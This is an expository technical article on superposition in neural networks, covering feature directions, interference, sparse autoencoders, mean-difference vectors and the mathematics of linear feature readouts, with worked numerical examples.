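# How features are read out and how interference arises in superposed neural representations

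## Background: states, feature directions and superposition

Superposition lets a neural network represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, want to know what those numbers represent. Examining them one at a time often fails to show this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron (one unit of a layer, holding one number) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is one explanation for such mixtures. On this account, the meaningful units are directions in the space of all the layer's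 numbers, and there are more of these directions than there are numbers.

### The additive model

Fix one place in the network and one input. The activations at that place form a vector h of m numbers, which is the network's state there. In the model just mentioned the place is a layer of 512 neurons, so m = 512. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Its value f_i is a number for how strongly the property is present, and it is zero when the feature is inactive. Each feature also has a direction w_i, a vector of m numbers. If there are d features, the additive model is

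h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + ... + f_d w_d.

Every active feature adds its own direction to the state, scaled by its value, and inactive features add nothing. If only features 4 and 9 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the state is 2w_4 + 0.5w_9. If the directions are the columns of a matrix W and the feature values form a vector f, the state is h = Wf. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only this step from feature values to state is linear, and that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They also found it hard to define a feature, and considered three working definitions without committing to any.

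In a toy model, the equation is true by construction, because the experimenter picks the features and builds a network whose hidden layer computes Wf. In a trained language model, nobody knows the features beforehand, so the equation becomes the linear representation hypothesis. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes it with an approximation sign. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for a residual term that covers whatever the sum leaves out. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists linear representation and superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

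There is decent evidence for a weak form of the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues cite the old observation that the vectors some models assign to words support arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also evidence against the strong form, which claims that every concept is one direction. Shi and colleagues describe language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year on circles in two-dimensional planes, which a single number along a single direction does not capture, though what the circles mean is contested. The theory of superposition only requires the equation to hold for the particular features under study.

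### More directions than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. If all feature directions were orthogonal and of length one, we could read feature i by taking the dot product of h with w_i, which would return exactly f_i. But an m-dimensional space contains at most m mutually orthogonal directions, because such directions are linearly independent and the space contains at most m independent vectors. To prove the independence, suppose that some combination c_1 w_1 + ... + c_d w_d of mutually orthogonal directions equals zero. Taking the dot product of both sides with w_i shows that c_i times the squared length of w_i is zero, so every c_i must be zero. Therefore, when d exceeds m, at least one pair of feature directions has a nonzero dot product, which we call their overlap.

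Three features in a plane make a convenient example (d = 3, m = 2). Give them directions of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

- w_1 = (1, 0)
- w_2 = (-1/2, √3/2)
- w_3 = (-1/2, -√3/2)

The overlap of w_1 and w_2 is -1/2, and so is that of w_1 and w_3. The overlap of w_2 and w_3 is 1/4 - 3/4, which is also -1/2. The three vectors add up to zero. By the Welch bound, a classical result, some pair among d unit directions in m dimensions has an overlap of size at least √((d - m)/(m(d - 1))). For three directions in a plane this is exactly 1/2, so no other arrangement has a largest overlap that is smaller in size. Elhage and colleagues found this triangle in toy networks after training.

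The lower bound on overlap is much smaller in spaces with many dimensions. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the same formula gives about 0.04, and for 131,072 directions it gives about 0.044. An arrangement that reaches these bounds may not exist. However, for a fixed small overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Overlap depends only on the feature directions, but the interference that disturbs a reading also depends on the input. The dot product of the state with a readout vector v_i, which may or may not be w_i, gives an estimate of feature i's value. The other active features add to this estimate the sum of (v_i · w_j) f_j over all j other than i, and this sum is the interference. In the triangle, every overlap is -1/2 whatever the input. With each direction as its own readout vector, if only feature 2 is active, with value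 1, the reading of feature 1 is -1/2, although feature 1 is absent. If features 2 and 3 are both inactive, the interference on feature 1 is zero.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Prieto and colleagues use "interference" first for a condition on the directions alone and later for the sum that includes the feature values, which Shi and colleagues call "cross-talk". Elhage and colleagues use "interference" for squared dot products between directions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) infers that features "necessarily interfere" directly from the fact that the directions cannot all be orthogonal. It helps to check whether a paper's formula includes feature values.

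This distinction explains why features can share dimensions without too much interference. The overlaps are fixed once training ends, but they cause interference only when features are active, and many features are inactive on nearly every input. In the training data of Bricken and colleagues, for example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of inputs, they are active together on one input in 10,000.

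Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each is independently present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), and the network writes the first as +1 and the second as -1. A decoder that reads a positive state as the first feature and a negative state as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. Its expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores the first feature perfectly and treats the second as always absent has an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

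### The toy model of 2022

The current picture of superposition comes largely from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but the idea is older. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion to early work on embeddings, the vectors that networks assign to words and other items. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, and they set out to provide one.

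Their set-up is small enough to state in full. The input x is a list of n synthetic feature values (their x and n are the f and d used above). Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and the network then has to reconstruct the list from them:

x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

The matrix W^T W contains the overlaps of all pairs of directions, with the squared length of each direction on its diagonal. One can also view it as a circuit with a connection from every feature to the readout of every other. The vector b adds a constant bias to each feature's reading, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The readout is tied, so the same columns of W are used to write and read the features. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error, weighted by an importance that the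 experimenters assign to each feature. For comparison, the experimenters also trained an otherwise identical linear model without the ReLU.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. The ReLU model did the same as long as most features were active on most inputs. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important. These directions first formed antipodal pairs, in which one direction is exactly the negative of the other, and later formed other shapes. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

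This shows that superposition can happen in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what generalises to real networks, and they suspected that the tidy polygons were at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Their caution seems right, because the network in these basic experiments only has to store independent features and reconstruct them. The features of real text depend on one another, and a language model also has to compute with them.

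### What counts as superposition

Definitions of superposition differ in strictness. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, superposition means that a layer of dimension n linearly represents many more than n features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* counts any linear projection of the underlying variables into fewer dimensions, whether or not the variables can be recovered. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats encoding and readout separately. Linear representation restricts how the state depends on the features, while linear accessibility restricts the probes that read the features from the state.

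Prieto and colleagues give a definition with a part for each. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. there is a single decoder, a function from the state to estimated feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance.

R² measures how well a feature is recovered. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the estimate's average squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the estimate is no better than always guessing the feature's average. A tolerance of ε means every feature in the set must score at least 1 - ε.

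Without the second condition, two independent features written along the same direction would meet the definition, even though the state records only the sum of their values. Neither condition depends on the number of dimensions, so a few features in a layer with many dimensions can meet both. Having more than m directions does not ensure that both conditions hold. Shi and colleagues note that it guarantees one overlapping pair, but not that every feature overlaps another or that any decoder succeeds. Because R² averages over inputs, a network can satisfy the definition and still read out some rare combinations of features badly.

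The first condition is about directions rather than neurons, and an example from Shi and colleagues shows why. If two features are stored along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first neuron holds f_1 and the second holds f_2. If both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (-1, 1)/√2, the first neuron holds (f_1 - f_2)/√2 and the second holds (f_1 + f_2)/√2. Each neuron's value now depends on both features, which makes the neurons polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the dot product of the two directions is still zero, and the dot product of the state with either direction still gives that feature's value exactly.

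Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still mixed features. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training tends to produce the mixed neuron. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron by chance, even though each feature could have had its own dimension. Polysemantic neurons are therefore fairly weak evidence for superposition, although it was meant to explain them.

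### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network nobody supplies the matrix W, so researchers have to estimate the directions. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller-scale network that they train on recorded states of the first. Its encoder multiplies a state by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The result is a long list of numbers, most of them zero, which serve as the estimated feature values. Its decoder multiplies each of these numbers by a learned direction and adds up the results together with a constant vector, which should give back the original state. Training penalises the reconstruction error and also the sum of the estimated values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. The decoder thus holds the candidate directions, and the encoder does the reading. (The names are confusing, because in the definition of Prieto and colleagues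 the function that reads the values is the decoder.)

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion states from their 512-neuron layer. One direction they found responds to Arabic script. Arabic-script tokens are rare, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which this direction was active, while the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they removed the feature from the state, the model predicted Arabic-script tokens less well, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction. An SAE's output alone is much weaker evidence, because an SAE produces a list of directions whether or not the additive model holds. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

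## What the state looks like when a feature is active

An active feature adds its direction to the state, but the state usually points somewhere else, because the other active features add theirs too. In the triangle of directions at 120 degrees, suppose that features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. The state is

h = w_1 + w_2 = (1/2, √3/2).

This vector h has length one. Its cosine with both w_1 and w_2 (the dot product divided by both lengths) is 1/2, so it is 60 degrees from each. It equals -w_3, so the only feature direction on the same line as the state is that of the inactive feature. Someone who looked for the direction closest to the state would learn little about which features are active.

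### Many active features

The overlap between w_1 and w_2 is not what causes this. Suppose that k features are active with value 1 and that their directions are orthogonal and of length one. The dot product of the state with each active direction w_i is exactly 1. By Pythagoras, the length of the state is √k. Therefore

cos(h, w_i) = 1/√k.

For k = 64, the cosine is 0.125, an angle of about 83 degrees. If the values differ, the cosine is f_i divided by the square root of the sum of the squared values. A feature with value 3 among 63 others with value 1 has a cosine of 0.35.

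In superposition the directions are only nearly orthogonal, so these figures become approximate. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of the states in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, typically have an overlap of about 1/48 in magnitude. If the signs are also random, the other 63 active features typically shift the dot product with w_i by √63/48, or about 0.17, so the dot product stays fairly near 1. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses this approximation to estimate a feature's value as the dot product of the state with the feature's direction. The approximation relies on the interference mostly cancelling. If all 63 overlaps had the same sign, the shift would be about 1.3, more than the value itself.

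If an active feature's direction has a cosine of 0.125 with the state, that is about six times the cosine of 0.02 typical of an inactive feature with a random direction. An active feature can therefore stand out even though its angle to the state is large, and its cosine should be judged against those of inactive features.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) measures a feature's share of the state by taking the dot product of its contribution f_i w_i with the sum of all contributions, then dividing by the squared length of that sum. The shares add up to 1, so with 64 orthogonal features of equal value, each share is 1/64. A share can be negative if a contribution points against the sum of the others, but nearly all the shares in the paper's data lay between 0 and 1.

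### Differences between average states

Since a single state mixes many contributions, researchers often work with averages. They collect states from inputs that have some property and from inputs that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. The additive model determines what this produces. Let f_i be binary, and write E[f_j | f_i = 1] for the average value of feature j on inputs where feature i is active. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and f_i itself goes from 0 to 1, so

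When feature i is active, the average state h differs from its average when the feature is inactive by the feature's own direction w_i, plus the direction w_j of each other feature multiplied by the change in that feature's average value: E[h | f_i = 1] - E[h | f_i = 0] = w_i + Σ_(j≠i) (E[f_j | f_i = 1] - E[f_j | f_i = 0]) w_j.

Features with the same average value in both groups cancel, but any other feature leaves part of its direction in the difference. For example, if feature 2 is present 60% of the time with feature 1 and 10% of the time without it, and no other feature is associated with feature 1, the difference is w_1 + 0.5 w_2. Even if the two directions are orthogonal, this vector is 27 degrees from w_1. More data will not reduce this error, because the formula already describes the limit of infinitely many inputs.

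Weak associations also add up. If 100 other features with orthogonal directions are each 10 percentage points more common when feature 1 is active, their combined contribution to the difference is as long as w_1, and the cosine between the difference and w_1 falls to 0.71.

The difference equals w_i when feature i is independent of the others, and Makelov and colleagues worked in such a setting. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them then gives something to the other. They described each sentence by the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two, which were independent in their data. For each name or order, they averaged the states and subtracted the overall average. (For a binary feature present with probability p, this gives 1 - p times the difference above, so only the length changes.)

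In one experiment, researchers tried to change a name in the model's states by subtracting the vector for the old name and adding the vector for the new one. More than 80% of the time, the model's next word then matched the word it produced when they swapped in states from a sentence with the new name. This is fairly good evidence that the vectors capture something the model uses, although for the repeated name the match was often high without any edit.

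When attributes are not independent, Makelov and colleagues recommend a least-squares regression of the state on all the attributes at once. In the two-feature example, this regression returns w_1 and w_2 separately, while a regression on feature 1 alone again returns w_1 + 0.5 w_2. The remedy therefore works only for features that somebody has thought of and labelled.

Another option is to change one property of an input and leave the rest alone. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, made pairs of images with and without a concept by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands and altering parts of synthetic birds. They used these pairs to obtain a reference direction for each concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the reference than the weights of a linear classifier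 were. The linear classifier separated the two groups of images better, as one would expect of a readout vector. However, a timestamp may activate several features at once, such as "contains digits" and "contains text", and the pair shows only their combined effect.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) represents a language model's concepts of validity and plausibility as differences of means, with the classes taken from the model's own answers. A large cosine between two mean-difference vectors can come entirely from how often the concepts occur together in the sample of inputs. Suppose a model stores two concepts along orthogonal unit vectors w_1 and w_2, and each concept is 50 percentage points more common when the other is present. The difference vectors are then w_1 + 0.5 w_2 and w_2 + 0.5 w_1, and their cosine is 0.8.

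### What the directions of an SAE identify

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but its decoder directions avoid this problem only under some conditions. The usual training procedure fixes the length of each direction at one. The original length of w_i is a convention unless something else fixes the feature's scale, because doubling the direction and halving the feature's value leaves its contribution unchanged.

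Whether the direction itself is right depends partly on how many of the SAE's candidate features, called latents, can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on synthetic 20-dimensional states built from five known features with orthogonal directions. On average, two features were active, and feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents found all five directions. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was trained with an average of 1.8 active latents, and its directions for features 1 to 4 each moved towards that of feature 0. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, those four directions instead gained a negative component of feature 0's direction.

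This mixing comes from the training objective, not from superposition, since the true directions were orthogonal throughout. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. When too few latents can be active, a direction that covers two associated features reduces the error more than a direction that covers one, so an SAE can reconstruct the input better even though its directions are less accurate.

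Having too few latents in total has a similar effect. *Feature Hedging* (2025) considers a feature 2 that occurs only with feature 1, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". For an SAE with a single latent, the direction with the lowest error lies between w_1 and w_1 + w_2. The mean difference for feature 1 also lies in this range, since by the formula above it is w_1 + q w_2, where q is the fraction of inputs with feature 1 that also have feature 2.

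If two features always occur together with the same values, only w_1 + w_2 appears in the states, and no method that uses only those states can separate them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained SAEs on data in which two concepts, such as a science topic and positive sentiment, were perfectly correlated. Pushing a model's state along the direction that best matched one concept tended to change the generated text in several respects. The paper gives examples of this but no measured rate.

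A mean-difference vector measures how the state changes on average when a feature is present, in a particular sample of inputs. An SAE decoder direction is useful for reconstructing the states from a few parts. Either may differ from the vector that the feature itself adds, and both can include the directions of features that tend to occur with it.

### Constant offsets and normalisation

So far we have assumed that the state is zero when no feature is active. An SAE's decoder adds a constant vector c, which changes the model to h = c + Wf. This offset cancels in a difference of means. It shifts the dot product with w_i by c · w_i on every input, which a constant bias can correct. Its effect on angles is more of a problem. For example, if 64 features are active with orthogonal directions and value 1, an offset of length 8 that is orthogonal to all of them lowers the cosine of the state with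 each active direction from 0.125 to 0.088. It also raises the cosine between two such states that share no active features from 0 to 0.5.

The usual correction is to subtract the average state, but that average contains every feature's average contribution as well as c. After the subtraction, a value of zero means that the feature is at its average rather than absent. This shift is tiny for a feature active on 1% of inputs and substantial for one active on half.

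Offsets also affect how to interpret an SAE's scores. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both the fraction of variance explained and the cosine between a state and its reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained resembles R² but is computed entirely from variances, so a constant offset has no effect on it. An offset can change the cosine, however. Suppose that the average state is three times as long as the typical deviation from it, and that the deviation is orthogonal to the average. A reconstruction that always returns the average state then explains none of the variance, yet its cosine with the state is about 0.95.

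Normalisation layers make the length of the state matter in another way. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running state, and many of them rescale that state before the next layer reads it. A common version divides h by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √m. If w_i has length one, its dot product with the rescaled state is

√m · cos(h, w_i).

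The next layer therefore receives the cosine multiplied by a constant, rather than the original dot product. With m = 2,304 and 64 orthogonal active features of value 1, the rescaled reading of each is 48 × 0.125 = 6. With 256 such features, it is 3. The contribution of feature i has not changed and none of the new features overlaps with it, but its reading has halved. All the readings shrink by the same factor and keep their order, so this is not interference as defined earlier.

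Layer normalisation, another common version, first subtracts the average of the m numbers from each of them. This removes the part of each feature direction along (1, 1, ..., 1). Both versions usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, which changes the angles between feature directions. Overlaps measured before normalisation can therefore differ from those that affect the next layer.

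### How many features are active in language models

Nobody can count a language model's true features directly, so the available numbers describe SAEs. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, a set for Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs have about 16,000 latents for states of 2,304 dimensions. An average of 59 to 141 latents are active per token, depending on the layer. If their values were equal and their directions orthogonal, each active direction would have a cosine of 0.13 with the sum of the contributions when 59 latents are active, and 0.08 when 141 are.

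These counts are partly a choice. For each layer, the standard version is the one with the average closest to 100. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cover ten language models, have exactly 64 active latents on every token because the researchers set that number. Neither figure is a finding about how many features a model uses at once.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the right number of active latents. In their synthetic data, the average overlap between decoder directions was smallest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Around the same point, small sets of latents were best at predicting labelled properties of the text. Many publicly available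 SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so their directions may well mix associated features.

The evidence for 200 active latents is only suggestive. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlaps barely changed over a wide range above 200, and the researchers consider the measure better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. At 750 active latents, some directions seemed to get cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single number suits every latent.

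These latents explain much more of the state at some layers than at others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the *Gemma Scope* SAEs with about 16,000 latents left between 6% and 53% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's state unexplained. The lowest figure was at the first layer and the highest at layer 22, where the reconstruction is a sum of a hundred or so contributions. The measurements used prompts for particular tasks, so the shares could differ on ordinary text.

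A high variance-explained score can also mislead. On some tokens, a few coordinates of a language model's state take values far larger than the rest, which researchers call massive activations. If these put 90% of the variance along a single direction, an SAE that reconstructs only that direction correctly scores 0.9. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore needs both the unexplained variance and the share of the variance along the direction in which the states vary most. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends SAEs to every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, and the same caution applies to any variance scores computed with them.

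### Features that need more than one direction

When a model arranges the days of the week on a circle, as in the case mentioned earlier, the contribution of a day is

r (cos θ · a + sin θ · b),

where a and b are orthogonal directions of length one, r is the radius, and the angle θ depends on the day. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle centred at zero add up to zero. So if all seven days are equally common, the average contribution of "mentions a day" in this plane is zero, and a difference of means between texts with and without a day misses the plane entirely. Comparing Monday with the other six days gives a vector towards Monday's point, which is one direction in the plane and not the plane itself. More generally, as Shi and colleagues note, averages miss properties that change the spread of the states without changing their mean.

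Some evidence suggests that models use these planes. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which replacing the part of the state that lay in such a plane changed the model's answers to two kinds of templated question. This does not settle what the basic features are. Correlated features with one direction each can also form a circle when a layer squeezes them into fewer dimensions, so the shape alone is weak evidence against the one-direction account. The same survey describes a curve in a model performing a counting task. An SAE splits this curve into separate directions for different stretches, which shows that a long list of SAE features can come from one continuous quantity.

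A sum of directions also doesn't show how concepts are arranged. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck. If the state is only the sum of a duck vector w and a capybara vector, it is the same for both scenes. A network could avoid this by multiplying the upper animal's vector by a matrix A and the lower animal's by a different matrix B. The concept "duck" would then have two directions, Aw and Bw, and an SAE would probably list them as two features. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for this in trained networks but leave open whether it occurs.

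Such structure could account for some of the variance that SAEs leave unexplained, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. But the SAE may also have missed rare features that do have a single direction, or estimated the values of known features badly. The size of the unexplained part does not distinguish between these causes. Researchers can still preserve this part when they edit a state. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* removes a set of features by subtracting their estimated contributions from the original state, instead of replacing the state with the SAE's reconstruction, which lacks the unexplained part.

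## Reading a feature with a linear map

A linear readout takes the dot product of the state with a readout vector v_i, and a neuron in the next layer starts by doing the same with its own weights. Suppose that the state is h = Wf + ξ, where ξ is whatever the sum of feature contributions leaves out. Shi and colleagues split the reading accordingly:

v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (v_i · w_j) f_j + v_i · ξ.

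The term with f_i is the signal, the sum over the other features is the interference, and v_i · ξ is the residual. The reading equals f_i if v_i · w_i is 1 and the other two terms are zero. The interference depends on the dot products of the readout vector with the other feature directions, not on the overlaps among the feature directions. A different readout vector can therefore give less interference from the same state.

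If the readout vectors are the columns of a matrix V, and we ignore the residual, the vector of all readings is V^T W f. Entry (i, j) of V^T W is how much the reading of feature i rises when the value of feature j rises by 1. A perfect readout would make V^T W the identity matrix.

### The tied readout

With a tied readout, V = W, and the matrix becomes W^T W, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its diagonal entries multiply the signals, and its off-diagonal entries, the overlaps, multiply the interfering features. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, W^T W has 1 on the diagonal and -1/2 elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readings are the first column of this matrix. The reading for feature 1 is correct, but the readings for the two inactive features are -1/2 instead of 0.

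The readings are worse when all three features are active. In *Reading and Writing with Projections*, McCormick stores the bass, volume and treble settings of a loudspeaker along three such directions. The values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 are read back as 0.35, -0.1 and -0.25. The treble reading is the sum of a signal of 0.4 and interference of -0.4 from bass and -0.25 from volume.

The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why one would use W^T as a readout. For feature directions of length one, this readout is exact if they are orthogonal and close to the best linear readout if they are nearly orthogonal. It also leaves the toy model with only one matrix to train and inspect. One can see what happened to each feature from W^T W, where a feature that the network dropped has a zero on the diagonal, and one stored without interference has a 1 there and zeros in the rest of its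 row and column. The post notes that this argument ignores the ReLU that follows the readout in the toy model.

### Exact reading of independent directions

McCormick also stores two settings along two almost perpendicular directions, and reads the values 0.8 and 0.5 back as 0.79 and 0.49. The tied readout causes this error, because two directions that do not lie on the same line always allow an exact reading, however large their overlap. McCormick instead attributes the error to the directions not being orthogonal.

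Take two directions at 60 degrees to each other:

- w_1 = (1, 0)
- w_2 = (1/2, √3/2)

Their overlap is 1/2, so the tied readings are f_1 + f_2/2 and f_2 + f_1/2. Now use these readout vectors instead:

- v_1 = (1, -1/√3)
- v_2 = (0, 2/√3)

Then v_1 · w_1 = 1 and v_1 · w_2 = 1/2 - 1/2 = 0, while v_2 · w_1 = 0 and v_2 · w_2 = 1. Each reading equals its feature's value on every input, including inputs where both features are active, so the interference is zero even though the overlap is still 1/2.

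Each readout vector is orthogonal to the other feature's direction and long enough that its dot product with its own feature's direction is still 1. This works for any number of linearly independent directions. If the directions are the columns of W, the readout vectors are the columns of V = W(W^T W)^(-1), which satisfies V^T W = I. The inverse exists exactly when the columns of W are linearly independent.

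The exact readout makes the residual term larger. Suppose ξ adds independent noise of variance s² to each coordinate of the state. The noise in a reading then has variance s² times the squared length of the readout vector. That squared length is 1 for w_1 and 4/3 for v_1, so the exact readout has a third more noise variance. For two directions at an angle θ, the squared length of the exact readout vector is 1/sin² θ, which is about 33 at 10 degrees. At that angle, the readout vector for feature 1 is 80 degrees from w_1, so most of what it picks up has little to do with w_1.

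If both features have variance 1, the tied readout has a squared error of cos² θ + s² per feature and the exact one has s²/sin² θ. The exact readout is therefore better only when s² is below sin² θ, which is 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0.03 at 10 degrees. The linear readout with the lowest error lies in between. For uncorrelated features of variance 1 it is

V = (W W^T + s² I)^(-1) W.

This becomes the exact readout as the noise goes to zero. As the noise grows, it approaches W/s², a scaled version of the tied readout.

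### Why the exact readout fails when features outnumber dimensions

When d exceeds m, no V can read every feature exactly. Exact readout requires V^T W to equal the d-by-d identity matrix, which has rank d, but V^T W passes through a space of m dimensions and so has rank at most m. In the triangle example, the three directions add up to zero, so w_1 = -w_2 - w_3. A readout vector orthogonal to both w_2 and w_3 is therefore also orthogonal to w_1, so any readout that responds to feature 1 must also respond to feature 2 or feature 3.

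The limit rules out reading all the features exactly, but a linear map can still read feature i exactly whenever w_i is not a linear combination of the other directions. For example, if we add a third dimension to the triangle's plane and store a fourth feature along it, the map can read that feature exactly even though d is still larger than m.

We can calculate the total unavoidable error. We assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, that their directions have length one, and that there is no residual. The expected squared error, summed over all features, is then the sum of the squared entries of V^T W - I.

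For the tied readout, the diagonal of W^T W - I is zero, so the error is the total squared overlap, the sum of (w_i · w_j)² over all ordered pairs of different features. To find its minimum, note that W^T W has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and that they add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is d. The sum of the squares of m numbers with a fixed total is smallest when they are all equal. Here each would be d/m, which gives d²/m. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries. The diagonal entries account for d of it, so the total squared overlap is at least

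d²/m - d = d(d - m)/m.

The total error of any linear readout is at least d - m. Because W takes d numbers to m, it maps at least d - m mutually orthogonal, unit-length combinations of feature values to zero. Every linear readout then returns zero for these combinations, so each adds at least 1 to the error. If the feature directions span the whole space, the readout V = W(W^T W)^+ attains this minimum, where the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix where possible and returns zero elsewhere.

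In the triangle, these bounds are 1.5 and 1. The tied readout attains the first because its six overlaps each contribute 1/4. Equal values of all three features cancel out in the representation, and the best readout removes this shared part by subtracting the average of the three values from each. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings are 2/3, -1/3 and -1/3. This readout understates the active feature by a third, but its false readings of the absent features are a third smaller than the tied readout's.

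The improvement comes only from scaling down the readings. The best readout vectors in the triangle are (2/3)w_1, (2/3)w_2 and (2/3)w_3, which point along the feature directions but are shorter. The ratio of false to true readings is therefore still -1/2. The total error falls because the scaling reduces the squared error from false readings by more than it increases the squared error from true ones. The same holds for every arrangement that attains the tied bound, where the best readout is W multiplied by m/d. Shi and colleagues note that its error is smaller than the tied one by a factor of d/m.

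Both readouts do badly when d is much larger than m. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the tied readout has an average error of at least 7 per feature, compared with 1 for always guessing each feature's mean. The best linear readout has an average error of at least 0.875, so its average R² is at most m/d, or 1/8. Making the features sparse does not by itself raise R², because it reduces each feature's variance and the error in the same proportion. In the example of two features stored as +1 and -1 in one dimension, Shi and colleagues find that the best linear readout has an R² of 1/2 however rarely the features occur. Adding a ReLU after the readout can give a much better result in that example.

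These averages do not say how the error falls on individual features. A useful statistic for this is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues call it the dimensionality of a feature, and others call it capacity. Under the assumptions above, it has a simple meaning for reading. The numerator is the variance that feature i itself contributes to its tied reading, and the denominator is the variance of the whole reading. C_i is therefore the R² of the tied reading once we have rescaled it as well as possible. It is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, 2/3 in the triangle, 1/2 in an antipodal pair and 2/5 in the pentagon. The values of C_i add up to at most m, so if some features read well, less is left for the rest.

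The assumption that features are uncorrelated also matters. Suppose exactly one of the triangle's three features is active on every input, always with value 1. The state carries no information about the sum of the three values, but that sum is now always 1. Adding 1/3 to each of the readings 2/3, -1/3 and -1/3 therefore gives 1, 0 and 0, which recovers all three features exactly from two dimensions.

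### Filters and patterns

A vector that reads a feature well can thus point in a quite different direction from the vector that the feature adds to the state. Neuroscientists met the same problem with recordings of brain activity, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) treated it in general in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the vector that extracts a signal from the data its filter (v_i here) and the vector that the signal adds to the data its pattern (w_i here).

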